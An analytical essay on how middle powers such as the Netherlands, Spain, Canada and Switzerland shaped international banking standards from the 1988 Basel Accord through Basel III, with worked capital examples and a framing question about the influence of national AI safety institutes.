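# How middle powers shaped international technical standards, and what this means for AI safety institutes

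## Middle powers, technical standards and how to tell expertise from market power

An international technical standard is a specification, shared by several countries, for how to measure, build or supervise something. Most are not binding by themselves. They take effect when governments write them into domestic law, or when firms find that customers and foreign authorities expect them. One example is the rule that a bank active across borders should hold capital (mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) worth at least 8 percent of its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Simmons found in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that many developing countries adopted this rule although they had not helped draft it and had no duty to follow it.

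A country benefits when its existing practice becomes the international standard, because it has little to change at home while its competitors may have to retrain staff, redesign products or raise money. The largest economies do most of the writing, but in bank supervision, nuclear-test monitoring, computer security and several other fields, states with modest markets and strong specialists also supplied part of the content. How much of their success came from expertise, and how much from a large state wanting the same thing, varies from case to case. The same question now applies to AI, because a number of governments whose countries build none of the most capable models have set up public bodies to test them.

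### The terms

Many standards come from regulatory networks, which are standing groups of national agencies that deal directly with one another and agree on common rules or methods without a treaty. One example is the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors and central banks write the standards for bank capital. In financial networks, according to Simmons, a few national officials meet briefly and intensively on a narrow problem and produce a non-binding text, because markets would overtake a slow formal negotiation. This makes knowledge of the subject especially valuable.

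A middle power is a state that has international influence but is not one of the dominant powers in a given field. Switzerland is a middle power in banking. In 1998 its banks supplied domestic credit equal to 177 percent of national output, compared with 162 percent in the United States, but its economy was far smaller.

Which states count as middle powers depends on the field. The United Kingdom is a leading market in finance, but most writers place it among the middle powers in AI. Simmons treats it, with the United States, as one of two countries that dominate finance; London alone had more than 550 international banks when she wrote. For AI, definitions vary. *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins, 2026), a Chatham House paper, counts any country of international influence other than the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose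 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) calls the term contested and uses a different test, which is that no developer headquartered in the jurisdiction has trained a frontier model. It defines this as a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current level of capability, with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations in training. Its list of twenty includes the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Singapore, but also Kenya, Japan and the European Union, which scholars of trade regulation usually treat as a great power. Because the United Kingdom has market power in finance, a British success in bank regulation is weak evidence for what expertise can do, while one in AI testing might be better evidence.

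An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates advanced AI models by running structured tests of what they can or will do, including tests for dangerous abilities. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, was founded while Rishi Sunak was prime minister. Several others have also changed their names, and some of them cooperate through an international network.

Market power is influence that comes from controlling access to a large market or to the leading firms. Expertise is influence that comes from data, methods, trained staff or working experience that others lack. The two are hard to tell apart because the same countries usually have both. Simmons observed that much of the world's skill in financial regulation was in the United States and the United Kingdom, and that what regulators elsewhere called best practice usually came from there. Middle powers are worth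 studying because they can have expertise without much market power.

### Who writes international standards

The political scientist Daniel Drezner, summarising his book *All Politics Is Global* in Cato Unbound (2007), argues that governments that regulate large markets, by which he means the United States and the European Union, make the rules that others follow. In his view, agreement between them is both necessary and sufficient for effective international regulation, and whether they agree depends on how much each would have to change at home. For the technical management of the internet the changes were small, and a common regime followed. For genetically modified crops, farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups had a great deal invested in the existing national rules, so the two powers kept rival standards and the rest of the world split between them. Smaller states can obstruct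 business in bodies where every country has a seat, but the great powers then take the business elsewhere. When this happened at the International Telecommunication Union, they created ICANN, the organisation that manages internet names and addresses.

Simmons makes a similar argument about finance and explains the mechanism in more detail. Regulators in the dominant financial centre change a rule for domestic reasons. The outcome depends on whether foreign regulators gain by copying the change, and on whether their failure to copy it would hurt the dominant centre. Foreign regulators gain by copying capital rules, for example, because a bank from a country with lax rules looks like a risky partner. Market pressure is then the main reason the rules spread. If foreign regulators would rather not copy a change and their refusal hurts the dominant centre, the centre applies political pressure,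 often through an international body that it supports for the purpose. Either way, any later negotiations are "merely splitting hairs", because the first change has already settled most of the matter.

Under either theory, a small state with excellent specialists has little influence. It may get a seat and do some of the drafting, but Drezner argues that such states affect only the process of governance, not its outcomes. If the final text resembles what the small state asked for, the most likely reason is that a large state had already chosen the same thing.

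Control over something others need can also substitute for a large market, at least until they find a way around it. Bargaining strength belongs to whoever can set the rules that will apply if talks fail. *Even Giants Need a Club* (Bach and Newman, 2005) retells a case from civil aviation. After the Second World War, aircraft had to land and refuel often, so Britain's scattered territories gave its negotiators an edge over the Americans. Britain lost that edge when later aircraft needed fewer stops.

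Bach and Newman object to market size as an explanation because American influence over securities rules grew fastest when the relative size of the American market was shrinking. Between 1983 and 1991 the American stock market went from almost five times the size of the main European markets to less than twice their size, and over the same period American regulators began deliberately exporting their rules. Bans on insider trading, an American speciality, existed in 11 of 67 countries with stock exchanges in 1980 and in 83 of 97 by 1998. Bach and Newman attribute American influence to regulatory capacity, the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce market rules at home, which Europe then lacked. In a later article, Bach and Newman (2007) trace Europe's rise as a rule-maker to the growth of its regulatory institutions.

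Capacity has three components, and Bach and Newman multiply them instead of adding them up:

capacity = expertise × coherence × power to sanction

Coherence means that one agency clearly speaks for the country on the subject. Power to sanction means that the agency can fine foreign firms, damage their reputation or shut them out. Because the terms multiply, a zero in any of them makes the total zero. With invented scores between 0 and 1, an agency with superb staff and a clear mandate but almost no power to punish (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) scores about 0.08, while a middling agency with real powers (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6) scores 0.15. Capacity also gives a country influence only if its market is already large. Bach and Newman wrote about very large economies, so applying their argument to small states is an inference, but it implies that specialists without a market or sanctions behind them should achieve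 very little. The lack of sanctions is a particular weakness of AI safety institutes. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample the power to act on their findings.

Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli reach a more hopeful conclusion for small countries. They studied three private organisations: the board that writes international accounting standards, and ISO and IEC, which together produce 85 percent of international standards for manufactured goods. They surveyed more than two thousand firms and conducted over two hundred interviews. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), their summary for The Regulatory Review, they argue that influence in such bodies goes to countries whose firms and experts learn early what is on the agenda and then present a common position, and that it does not follow from the economic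 power of states. American institutions do this well in finance but badly in product standards, while the reverse is true of European ones, and each side tends to win where it is better organised.

If that is right, a small country with one competent national body and short lines of communication should do better than expected for the size of its market. But the main comparison is between the United States and Europe, two very large markets. It shows that organisation matters when markets are roughly equal in size. It doesn't show whether good organisation can make up for a small market, which is what middle powers need to know.

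The remaining theory begins with governments that do not yet know what they want. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on knowledge and power, took a term already in use, "epistemic community", and defined it more strictly, as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share

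- principles about what is worth pursuing,
- beliefs about what causes what,
- tests for deciding which claims are valid,
- a common set of practical problems to which they apply their skills.

Officials who face an unfamiliar technical problem ask such people to interpret it, and use the interpretation to work out where their country's interest lies. The experts take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes routine, and governments that have adopted it persuade others to do the same. Cooperation can then continue after the balance of power has changed. The cases in the issue include nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer.

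A small state's specialists matter most under this theory, provided that they are part of the network and arrive before the large states have settled their positions. Haas cautioned that the extent to which states act on such advice still depends heavily on the international distribution of power, and one contributor, studying the economic settlement after 1945, found expert agreement possible only in areas away from the main political fights. The evidence is also thinner than the theory's fame suggests. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) concluded that the idea had developed little since 1992 and that most research on it examined single cases, usually of scientists. Such cases can show how experts succeed but are a poor guide to how often they do. Even if an international community of seismologists or toxicologists prevails, the government that paid for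 some of them has perhaps only a small share in the result.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Who chairs a committee does not reliably show who influences its decisions. From the Basel Committee's creation in 1974 until about 2000, British or American officials held the chair for nineteen years by Simmons's count, and Dutch and Italian officials for four years each. A Dutch central banker became chair in 1988, but only after the central bankers had adopted the guidelines that became the 1988 accord. France and Germany never held the chair in that period, but that does not mean they had no say. *The Political Economy of Financial Regulation* (Haselmann, Sarkar and colleagues, 2022) found that in the later Basel negotiations, European regulators blocked most of the proposals that would have raised capital requirements.

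Comparing what a state asked for with what it got is also risky. A small state may have demanded a strict rule that was adopted because the United States wanted it for its own reasons or because a banking crisis had left no alternative. Even the demand is often hard to establish, because the Basel Committee does not publish its minutes. Haselmann and colleagues had to rely on leaks to the trade press, which they checked against speeches and official documents, and they could reconstruct positions for only five countries: the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, France and Japan. They found that a regulator was 30 percent more likely to oppose a proposal if its country's largest banks opposed it. The committee weakened, delayed or dropped 11 of 30 issues. A delegation may therefore be presenting the view of its country's biggest bank as technical judgement. No comparable dataset exists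 for Switzerland, Sweden or the Netherlands, the kind of country for which it would be most useful.

The remaining evidence comes from the participants. Their memoirs and interviews are often the only source for who proposed what, but these accounts overstate the participants' own influence. This is seldom dishonest, since people remember their own interventions best. Researchers who study lobbying are familiar with the problem. They can ask participants how much they achieved, ask others who mattered, or compare outcomes with what participants said they wanted, and the three methods give noticeably different results.

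### Four questions

No single test gets round all this, but four questions, put to each case, narrow the possibilities.

1. Did the middle power hold the position or method first? Dated papers, prototypes and national rules can settle this better than recollections. If the state took the idea from Washington or London, Simmons's account of copying fits and expertise explains little.

2. Did the adopted text or design follow it? A seat, a chair or a well-received presentation does not count. The wording, the formula or the equipment has to match, in enough detail to make coincidence unlikely.

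3. Did the governments of the large markets want the same thing anyway? This is where Drezner's theory gets its chance. The most telling cases are those in which a large state first preferred something else and moved, or had no settled view, as in the situations Haas describes.

4. Did the large states apply the result? Standards from regulatory networks become law only when each country implements them, and even the strongest authors sometimes decline. American regulators were the main promoters of Basel II, the 2004 revision of the capital rules, yet the United States had not implemented it when the financial crisis came, as Quaglia recounts in *The Politics of State Compliance with International ‘Soft Law’ in Finance* (2019). Her explanation is that regulators and large international banks dominate the negotiation abroad, while domestic banks and elected politicians get their turn when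 the rule comes home. Other standards are too loose for anyone to break. Drezner calls them "sham standards", a phrase that the legal scholar Kal Raustiala took up in his reply, Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007). A small state that writes such a text has won very little.

The answers need to be considered together. About the best evidence of expertise is a case where a middle power developed a method first, the method went into the final design despite a large state's indifference or reluctance, and the large state then used it. Where the large states wanted the same thing from the start, the specialists may still have decided what form it took, but this is a weaker claim and often the most that the documents can support.

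## The 1988 Basel Accord: a standard set by the largest markets

Specialists from small countries sat on the Basel Committee for nearly thirteen years before it agreed on a minimum level of bank capital, and it agreed then because the United States and Britain had first made their own deal. The case is a useful baseline because it shows that expertise did not produce a standard while the countries with the largest markets were undecided, and that agreement came quickly once they had decided.

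### What the rule required

Suppose a bank has assets of $1,000 million and owes $950 million to depositors and other creditors. Its capital is the difference, $50 million. If borrowers default on $30 million of loans, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay everyone, but a $60 million loss would exceed its capital and leave it unable to repay all its creditors.

How much capital is enough depends on what the bank owns, since a company is more likely to default than a rich country's government. Supervisors therefore multiply each asset by a percentage, the risk weight, and add up the results to get the bank's risk-weighted assets. The 1988 accord, published as the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), had five weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent. For an invented bank the sum looks like this:

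| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to other banks | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 300 | 50% | 150 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 570 |

The minimum was 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, which is $45.6 million in this example, so a bank with $50 million of capital meets it. If the bank then writes off $30 million of company loans, it has $20 million of capital against $540 million of risk-weighted assets, or 3.7 percent. It is still solvent, but it has to raise capital or lend less. A bank can also fall below the minimum without losing money. If, instead of taking the write-off, the same bank sells $100 million of government bonds and lends the proceeds to companies, its total assets stay the same, but the requirement rises to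 $53.6 million, which is more than its $50 million of capital.

At least half of the required capital had to be "tier 1", meaning shares and published reserves of retained profits. The rest could be "tier 2", which included weaker items such as hidden reserves and subordinated debt (borrowing that a failed bank repays only after its depositors and other creditors). Banks also had to hold capital against guarantees they had issued, although these do not appear among their assets. Most of the bargaining was over what counted as capital and which assets got a low weight, because these rules determined how hard the 8 percent target was to meet. Banks had until the end of 1992 to comply.

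### Expert discussion without a common ratio

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, which had eleven rich member countries despite its name, created the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. The failure of Herstatt, a West German bank, had disrupted currency markets earlier that year. Belgium, Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and Luxembourg (which was not in the Group) were half of the Committee's twelve member countries.

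*Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) uses the archives to show that the Basel Committee began as a club whose members wanted to exchange information and learn from one another, not to write common rules. According to *Capital adequacy and the Basel Accord of 1988*, a chapter of Goodhart's (2011) history of the Committee, continental European countries tended to require risk-weighted ratios in 1975, while the English-speaking members had no formal ratio. Germany did not accept subordinated debt as capital, while Luxembourg accepted up to 50 percent. The members described these differences to one another but did not try to decide which practice was best.

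The pressure for a common standard came from outside the Committee. In 1982 Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts, which put the solvency of several large banks in doubt. The following year, while debating a larger American contribution to the International Monetary Fund, the US Congress demanded a review of capital requirements for big American banks. It also asked that other countries adopt similar rules, because it feared that American banks would otherwise lose business (Amrein 2024, *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation*). Japanese banks operated with much less capital and were expanding fast in the United States.

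Paul Volcker, chairman of the US Federal Reserve, took the matter to the governors in 1984. He suggested a minimum of 5 percent of all assets, with no risk weights. The governors rejected this, but they gave the Committee a mandate to work on convergence and allowed its British chairman, Peter Cooke, to make recommendations that not every member supported. The Committee then measured the large banks' capital under several definitions and discussed targets of 10 and later 9 percent. Japan, France and Germany opposed the effort. The Committee calculated that French and Japanese banks were the ones that would fall short.

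By 1986 the specialists had much of what a standard needs, including data and a way of weighting risk, but they could not make a reluctant member accept a minimum capital ratio that would cost its banks money.

### The agreement between Washington and London

On 8 January 1987, after three months of talks, the American supervisors and the Bank of England published a joint proposal, bypassing the Committee. It contained a common definition of capital, a set of risk weights and a method for including guarantees and similar commitments. Britain already used risk weighting, but it was new in the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*. The Spectator's *Moles stop play* (1987) reported that the two countries' European partners learned of the agreement only when it happened and "were cross", and added that the important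 thing was to bring in Tokyo.

In the Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), the supervisors wrote only that they hoped other countries would follow. They had little need to write more, because a bank with worldwide business needed offices in New York and London and could operate there only with their consent. A bank that fell short of their shared standard risked restrictions or exclusion. It is uncertain how openly anyone made this threat, but it clearly sped up the talks, which had gone on for twelve years before the proposal and ended eighteen months after it. Japan joined the agreement later in 1987, the whole Committee agreed on a framework in December, and the governors endorsed the final version in July 1988.

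### Redistribution or a shared risk

Scholars disagree about what the accord was for. Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that it was meant to shift costs from American banks to Japanese ones. In their model, politicians propose international institutions to solve political problems at home. American politicians wanted banks to hold more capital, but the banks objected that they would lose business to Japanese competitors. A rule that also bound Japanese banks addressed both concerns, at Japan's expense. Japan had little reason to agree, and on their account it did so only after the United States had used its financial market power to rule out the status quo.

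*Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein 1989) starts from a problem all the supervisors shared. New financial instruments and cross-border business had made national rules largely ineffective for supervising global banks. A country that raised its capital requirement alone would make its banks safer but less competitive, while a country that didn't would keep both the business and the risk. A common minimum removes this dilemma for every country, including those that have to be pushed into adopting it.

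The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors's account of how agreement came about. If a common danger had been enough, the debt crisis should have produced a ratio in 1983 or 1984, but the governors turned one down. The evidence on motives is more mixed. Commenting on a later paper by Kapstein in *Architects of Stability?*, Goodhart wrote that regulators had their own reasons for wanting more capital, but that domestic banks would not accept higher ratios without protection from foreign competition. If so, regulators wanted safety but Japanese competition stood in the way, and each account describes part of the same policy.

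Japan was also harmed less than the redistribution argument implies. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura, 2005), a thesis based partly on interviews with Japanese officials, found that the finance ministry used the international rules to justify policies it already wanted at home. The final text allowed banks to count as capital 45 percent of the unrealised gains on shares they had held for years, which suited Japanese banks well. Japan then applied the accord weakly through the 1990s.

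Redistribution also does not easily explain why countries with no duty to adopt the accord did so. Bryce Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s. This spread fits the market pressure Simmons described better than it fits a plan to tax Japanese banks.

### What the smaller members contributed

Specialists from the smaller members still contributed. Continental European countries used risk weighting before the United States did, and Switzerland had had legal minimum capital ratios since the 1930s. In the 1970s an advisory committee of the European Economic Community worked out a simple set of weights. Drach identified at least eight Basel Committee members who also served on that committee at some point, four of them from the Netherlands or Luxembourg.

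Amrein's description of the European scheme makes it possible to compare the main weights with the two later texts:

| Type of asset | European committee, 1970s | US–UK proposal, January 1987 | Basel accord, July 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government debt | 0% for member states and a list of other countries | 10% or 25% for the bank's own government, depending on maturity | 0% or a low weight for a defined group of rich countries |
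| Loans to banks | 20% within the same group of countries | 25% up to one year, otherwise 100% | 20% within the group, and up to one year elsewhere |
| Home mortgages | Each country decides | 100% | 50% |
| Loans to companies | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The final accord's treatment of government debt and bank loans is closer to the European scheme than to the Anglo-American one. Volcker had asked for an unweighted ratio in 1984, so the United States had also changed its position on the basic method. The continental Europeans therefore do well on the first two of the four questions, because they had the method early and the adopted text resembles theirs.

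Credit is hard to assign. The Americans accepted risk weights in talks with Britain, which used them by then, so any Dutch or Belgian influence on the Americans probably came through Britain. The choice of the favoured group of countries was more political. The most important reason the Committee gave for it was that the European Community insisted on treating claims on all its member states alike. Seven of the twelve countries on the Committee belonged to the Community, which was writing its own capital rules at the same time. Luxembourg got what it wanted as part of a very large market.

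The definition of capital was also a compromise, and Switzerland did moderately well from it. Swiss banks had counted hidden reserves towards their required capital since 1961, and the Committee let them continue, but only in tier 2. Switzerland could accept this limit because its banks were comparatively well capitalised and meeting the standard did not look difficult for them. Several members also persuaded the Committee to extend the 50 percent mortgage weight to rented housing, because few people in their countries owned their homes. The Basel Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, which announced this change, does not name them. Another unnamed member tried to have tier 2 abolished and failed. The 8 percent figure had little basis in theory. Amrein reports that Goodhart thought it "emerged naturally", because most banks already had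 between 7 and 10 percent.

The best evidence for a small country's expertise comes from the Committee's earlier, less famous work. In May 1975 Huib Muller of the Dutch central bank, who later chaired the Committee, wrote a paper on which country should supervise a bank's foreign offices. He gave the home country most of the responsibility for solvency and the host country most of it for liquidity (the bank's ability to meet payments as they fall due). The Committee redrafted the paper and sent it to the governors that autumn, and it became known as the Concordat. Muller's paper described what some supervisors, including those of the Nordic countries, already did.

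Two years later his colleague Hugo Coljé presented a paper on consolidation, which means judging a bank together with all its foreign subsidiaries. Without consolidation, a bank could escape its home country's ratio by moving business into a subsidiary abroad. Japan had only begun to consider the idea. Swiss banks fought consolidation because it revealed that several of them had too little capital. A Swedish delegate who could not convince his colleagues in Stockholm hoped a report to the governors would help. The governors endorsed consolidation in December 1978, the European Community made it law in 1983, and the 1988 accord applied to banks on a consolidated basis.

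Dated papers show that a middle power, the Netherlands, wrote the first draft of the rule on consolidation, and the rule lasted. But the United States had favoured consolidation from the start, so the only large country the Dutch had to win over was Japan, which was still undecided. On how much capital banks must hold, Japan, France and Germany were all opposed, and no draft was good enough to settle the question.

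### Basel II and the banks' own experts

The 1988 risk weights were crude. A loan to a very secure company counted the same as a customer's overdraft, so a bank could take more risk, and earn more, without holding more capital. In 1998 the Committee started work on Basel II. Its main innovation was to let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were.

Lall, in *Reforming Global Banking Standards*, traces this idea to the Institute of International Finance, a lobby for major American and European banks, which had been pressing for it since November 1997. Supervisors were doubtful at first. Bank of England staff saw "significant hurdles" in September 1998, and two Federal Reserve economists found that the rating systems of large American banks were much less advanced than people assumed. The Committee's first draft, in June 1999, had a few paragraphs on it. Its working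 group on credit risk then began informal work with the lobby, and the second draft, in January 2001, set out the method in full. Small banks noticed only then, and an officer of an American association of community banks said the approach was by that time "already set in stone".

In a 2006 study of the likely effects, banks using the most advanced method would need up to 26.7 percent less capital, while those using the standard method would need 1.7 percent more.

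Lall regards this as capture, meaning that the regulated firms had taken control of the regulator. Goodhart, in the same comments on Kapstein, thought that such charges went too far, and that large banks benefited because the Committee was looking for best practice. The early doubts at the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve weaken Goodhart's explanation, since their own staff had not found the practice especially good. Still, the large banks had working models and years of loan data that the supervisors lacked, and had offered both before there was a text to amend. The small banks raised a serious objection about competition, but they did so about two years too late and had no alternative method to propose.

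## Basel III: what Spain, Canada and Switzerland contributed and who applied it

The banking crisis that began in 2007 showed that a bank could meet the Basel minimum comfortably and still need a government rescue. In December 2010 the Basel Committee published Basel III, which raised the minimum for common equity (ordinary shares and retained profits, which absorb losses first) from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. It also added a 2.5 percent buffer, and a bank that draws on it must cut back dividends and bonuses.

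Other parts of Basel III were new to the international rules, but some middle powers already had versions of them. Since 2000, Spain had required its banks to set money aside for bad years. Canada had limited banks' total assets to a multiple of their capital since the 1980s, and Switzerland introduced a similar rule in 2008. Canada and Switzerland also promoted bonds that turn into shares, or lose their value, if the issuing bank gets into trouble. The international rules differ from the national ones in all these cases, and Americans had two of the ideas at least as early.

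### Who ran the Committee

Officials from middle powers chaired the Basel Committee throughout the work on Basel III. The last chair from a dominant market was William McDonough of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who left in 2003, according to the list of past chairs in the Committee's *Organisation and governance*. Jaime Caruana of Spain followed him, then Nout Wellink of the Netherlands (2006 to 2011), Stefan Ingves of Sweden (2011 to 2019) and Pablo Hernández de Cos of Spain. Erik Thedéen of Sweden took over in June 2024 (Basel Committee, 2024). The list has a gap. It names no Italian, although Simmons counted four years under an Italian chair before 2000.

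The chair convenes and runs the meetings, guides the work between them and speaks for the Committee in public, but has no power to adopt a standard. The members decide by consensus, and a separate body of central bank governors and heads of supervision appoints the chair and must endorse major decisions. A chair can presumably speed up work on one proposal and delay another, but the three elements traced here did not come from the Netherlands, whose central bank president chaired the Committee when it agreed on them.

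The Basel Committee's membership changed more than its leadership. In November 2008 the United States hosted a summit in Washington for the leaders of the G20, a group of large advanced and emerging economies. Early the next year the Committee admitted every G20 country that was not already a member, including China, India and Brazil (Walter 2019, *Emerging Countries in Global Financial Standard Setting*). After a further enlargement in 2014 it had 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions. The countries admitted in 2009 had seats when Basel III was negotiated, but the main dispute over capital and liquidity was between the United States and Europe.

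### From Spanish provisions to an international buffer

A provision is the amount a bank deducts from its profits to cover losses it expects on its loans. Under ordinary accounting, provisions follow defaults, so they are small in a boom, when banks make many of their worst loans, and large in a recession, when banks can least afford them. Spain was an extreme case. In 1999 it had the lowest ratio of provisions to loans in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and over the 1990s the ratio moved almost exactly opposite to economic growth (a correlation of −0.97). Saurina, who headed the financial stability department of the Banco de España, the Spanish central bank, reports these figures in *Loan loss provisions in Spain. A working macroprudential tool*.

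Spain also had an unusual reason to act. It had just adopted the euro, so it could no longer raise interest rates to slow a credit boom, and the rates that the European Central Bank set for the whole currency area were too low for Spain. The Banco de España first tried to persuade banks to lend more cautiously, without success. In July 2000 it used its authority over bank accounting to require an extra provision, which became known as a dynamic provision. From 2005 the formula was

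general provision = α × growth in loans + β × total loans − specific provisions

Specific provisions cover losses on loans that have already gone bad. The coefficient α is the average loss expected on new loans of a given type, and β is the average specific provision over a business cycle. For loans to small firms, the Banco de España set α at 1.8 percent and β at 0.65 percent.

Suppose a bank's loans to small firms grow from €900 million to €1,000 million in a good year and its specific provisions are only €2 million. The formula gives 1.8 + 6.5 − 2, so the bank puts €6.3 million into a reserve fund. After several such years, a recession comes. Loans shrink to €950 million and specific provisions jump to €20 million. The formula gives −0.9 + 6.2 − 20, or about −€14.7 million, so the bank takes €14.7 million out of the fund. Its profits fall by €5.3 million instead of €20 million. The fund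 had a limit, which for this bank would be €22.5 million at the peak, so a long recession could empty it.

The actual fund worked much like this at first. Saurina showed that between mid-2007 and mid-2009, specific provisions rose from about 0.05 to 0.5 percent of lending, while total provisions rose only from about 0.15 to 0.35 percent. He also conceded that the tool had not controlled the lending cycle. Credit growth reached nearly 25 percent in 2006.

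*Dynamic Provisioning* (Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero, 2013) compares Spain's credit boom with the simulations the Banco de España made when it designed the system. The designers had assumed a four-year boom with credit growing 13 percent a year, but the real one lasted eight years and averaged 16 percent. Spain had also loosened the rule halfway through, in 2004. International accounting bodies objected that it let banks smooth their profits and hid their true condition, and Spanish banks complained that their European competitors had no such burden. Reserves looked excessive at the time, at almost five times the value of bad loans. When the recession came, investors wanted to see more capital, so banks could not run the reserves down as planned. By 2012, new charges for property losses had absorbed what was left.

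Early in the crisis, many regulators saw Spain's system of dynamic provisions as a model for international reform. Fernández de Lis and García-Herrero give two reasons why the Basel Committee chose a capital buffer instead. First, American and European accounting bodies could not agree on common rules for provisions, so a capital buffer was easier to introduce because the Committee controlled the capital rules itself. Second, as the crisis deepened, it became clear that dynamic provisions had not prevented serious trouble at some Spanish savings banks.

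The capital buffer works as follows. Each country's authority divides all credit to households and non-financial firms by national output. It then compares this ratio with its own long-term trend, and the difference, in percentage points, is the credit-to-GDP gap. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) converts the gap into a suggested buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets:

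- gap of 2 points or less: 0 percent
- gap between 2 and 10 points: 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8 percent
- gap of 10 points or more: 2.5 percent

If credit stands at 126 percent of output and the trend is 120 percent, the gap is 6 percentage points and the suggested buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank's own requirement is the weighted average of the buffers in the countries where it lends. A bank with 40 percent of its relevant exposures in this country, and the rest in countries with no buffer, must hold an extra 0.5 percent. Foreign supervisors have to enforce the buffer, up to 2.5 percent, on their own banks' lending in the country. This addresses the complaint that Spanish banks had made about their competitors. Banks get up to twelve months' notice of an increase, while a cut takes effect immediately.

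The choice of the credit-to-GDP gap is based on *Countercyclical Capital Buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and colleagues, 2010), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee's secretariat. The paper, which the guidance cites by name, compared the gap with other possible signals, such as economic growth, property prices, bank profits and the interest premium on corporate bonds. Two of its five authors, Gabriel Jiménez and Carlos Trucharte, worked at the Banco de España. Jaime Caruana, who headed the BIS at the time, had been governor of the Banco de España for most of the early years of dynamic provisions.

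Spanish specialists had the idea early, ran it for a decade and helped write the study behind the international version, but the final design differs from theirs. Spain's provisions depended on each bank's own lending and followed a fixed formula. Drehmann and colleagues preferred a signal for the whole economy, because individual banks' figures varied too much for reasons specific to each bank, and they thought some judgement was unavoidable. Under the final guidance, authorities must calculate the credit-to-GDP gap but may depart from it if they explain why.

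The large countries already wanted something like Spain's rule, so Spain did not have to overcome their opposition. In 2009 a review by Britain's financial regulator considered a reserve that banks would build up in good years, and that April G20 leaders asked for better provisioning rules. But the large countries had not settled on a method. Spain's experience showed them that such a rule could work in practice, and what went wrong with it.

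Better evidence that the Spanish tool helped borrowers came after the Committee had decided. *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers and Credit Supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) used Spain's credit register, which records virtually every business loan in the country. When lending falls, it is hard to tell whether banks are lending less or firms are seeking less credit, so the study looked at firms that borrowed from several banks. If two banks change their lending to the same firm by different amounts in the same quarter, the firm's own condition cannot explain the difference.

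When Spain introduced the rule in 2000, banks that had to set aside more cut their lending to a given firm more than other banks did. After three quarters the firms had replaced the lost credit elsewhere, and the study found no effect on their assets, employment or survival. In the recession, firms could not replace credit so easily. For each additional percentage point of general provisions that its banks had built up before the crisis, a firm received 10 percent more credit, had 2.7 percent more employment and was one percentage point more likely to survive. Later estimates by the same economists were similar for credit but higher for employment, at 6 points. Two of the four economists worked at the central bank that had designed the rule, but comparing different banks' lending to the same firm is a strong method, and they also reported an unfavorable result, that the rule barely restrained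 the boom.

Many countries released their countercyclical capital buffers during the Covid-19 crisis. *The countercyclical capital buffer* (Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer, 2020) describes this as the tool's first wide use in a downturn. The United States had adopted the rule for its largest banks but had left the rate at zero, so it had nothing to release. Spain also kept its rate at zero for years. It announced a two-stage increase to 1 percent only in 2024, according to *Countercyclical capital in Spanish banks* (Berges, Morales and Restoy, 2024).

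### The leverage ratio

A leverage ratio ignores risk weights. It compares capital with everything the bank owns, so a government bond counts as much as a loan to a new company. Basel III requires tier 1 capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposure, which includes guarantees and similar commitments as well as assets. An invented bank with mostly low-risk assets and no such commitments shows why the two tests can disagree:

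| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds of a rich country's government | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| Highly rated securities | 300 | 20% | 60 |
| Loans to companies | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 260 |

The bank has $25 million of tier 1 capital. This is 9.6 percent of its risk-weighted assets, more than the 8.5 percent that Basel III requires with the permanent buffer included. But it is only 2.5 percent of total assets, so the bank fails the leverage test. It has to raise another $5 million of capital or shrink its total assets to $833 million. It could shrink by selling government bonds, which would not change its risk-weighted ratio. The leverage test is a precaution against wrong risk weights. If the highly rated securities lose 9 percent of their value, the loss is $27 million and the bank is insolvent.

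Canada's version inverted the ratio. Its supervisor limited a bank's assets to 20 times its capital, or up to 23 times with permission, and counted both tier 1 and tier 2 capital. The invented bank would have needed $50 million in total capital. No Canadian bank needed the government to inject capital during the crisis, which gave the rule a good reputation abroad, but Canada's banks also had plenty of stable deposits, and many of their mortgages carried state-backed insurance.

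Switzerland adopted a leverage ratio after the state had to rescue UBS, its largest bank, in October 2008. UBS had looked well capitalised under the risk-weighted rules. Within weeks of the rescue, the Swiss supervisor told UBS and Credit Suisse to hold capital worth at least 3 percent of assets for the whole group and 4 percent for the individual bank by 2013. It left domestic loans out of the calculation so that the banks would not cut lending at home.

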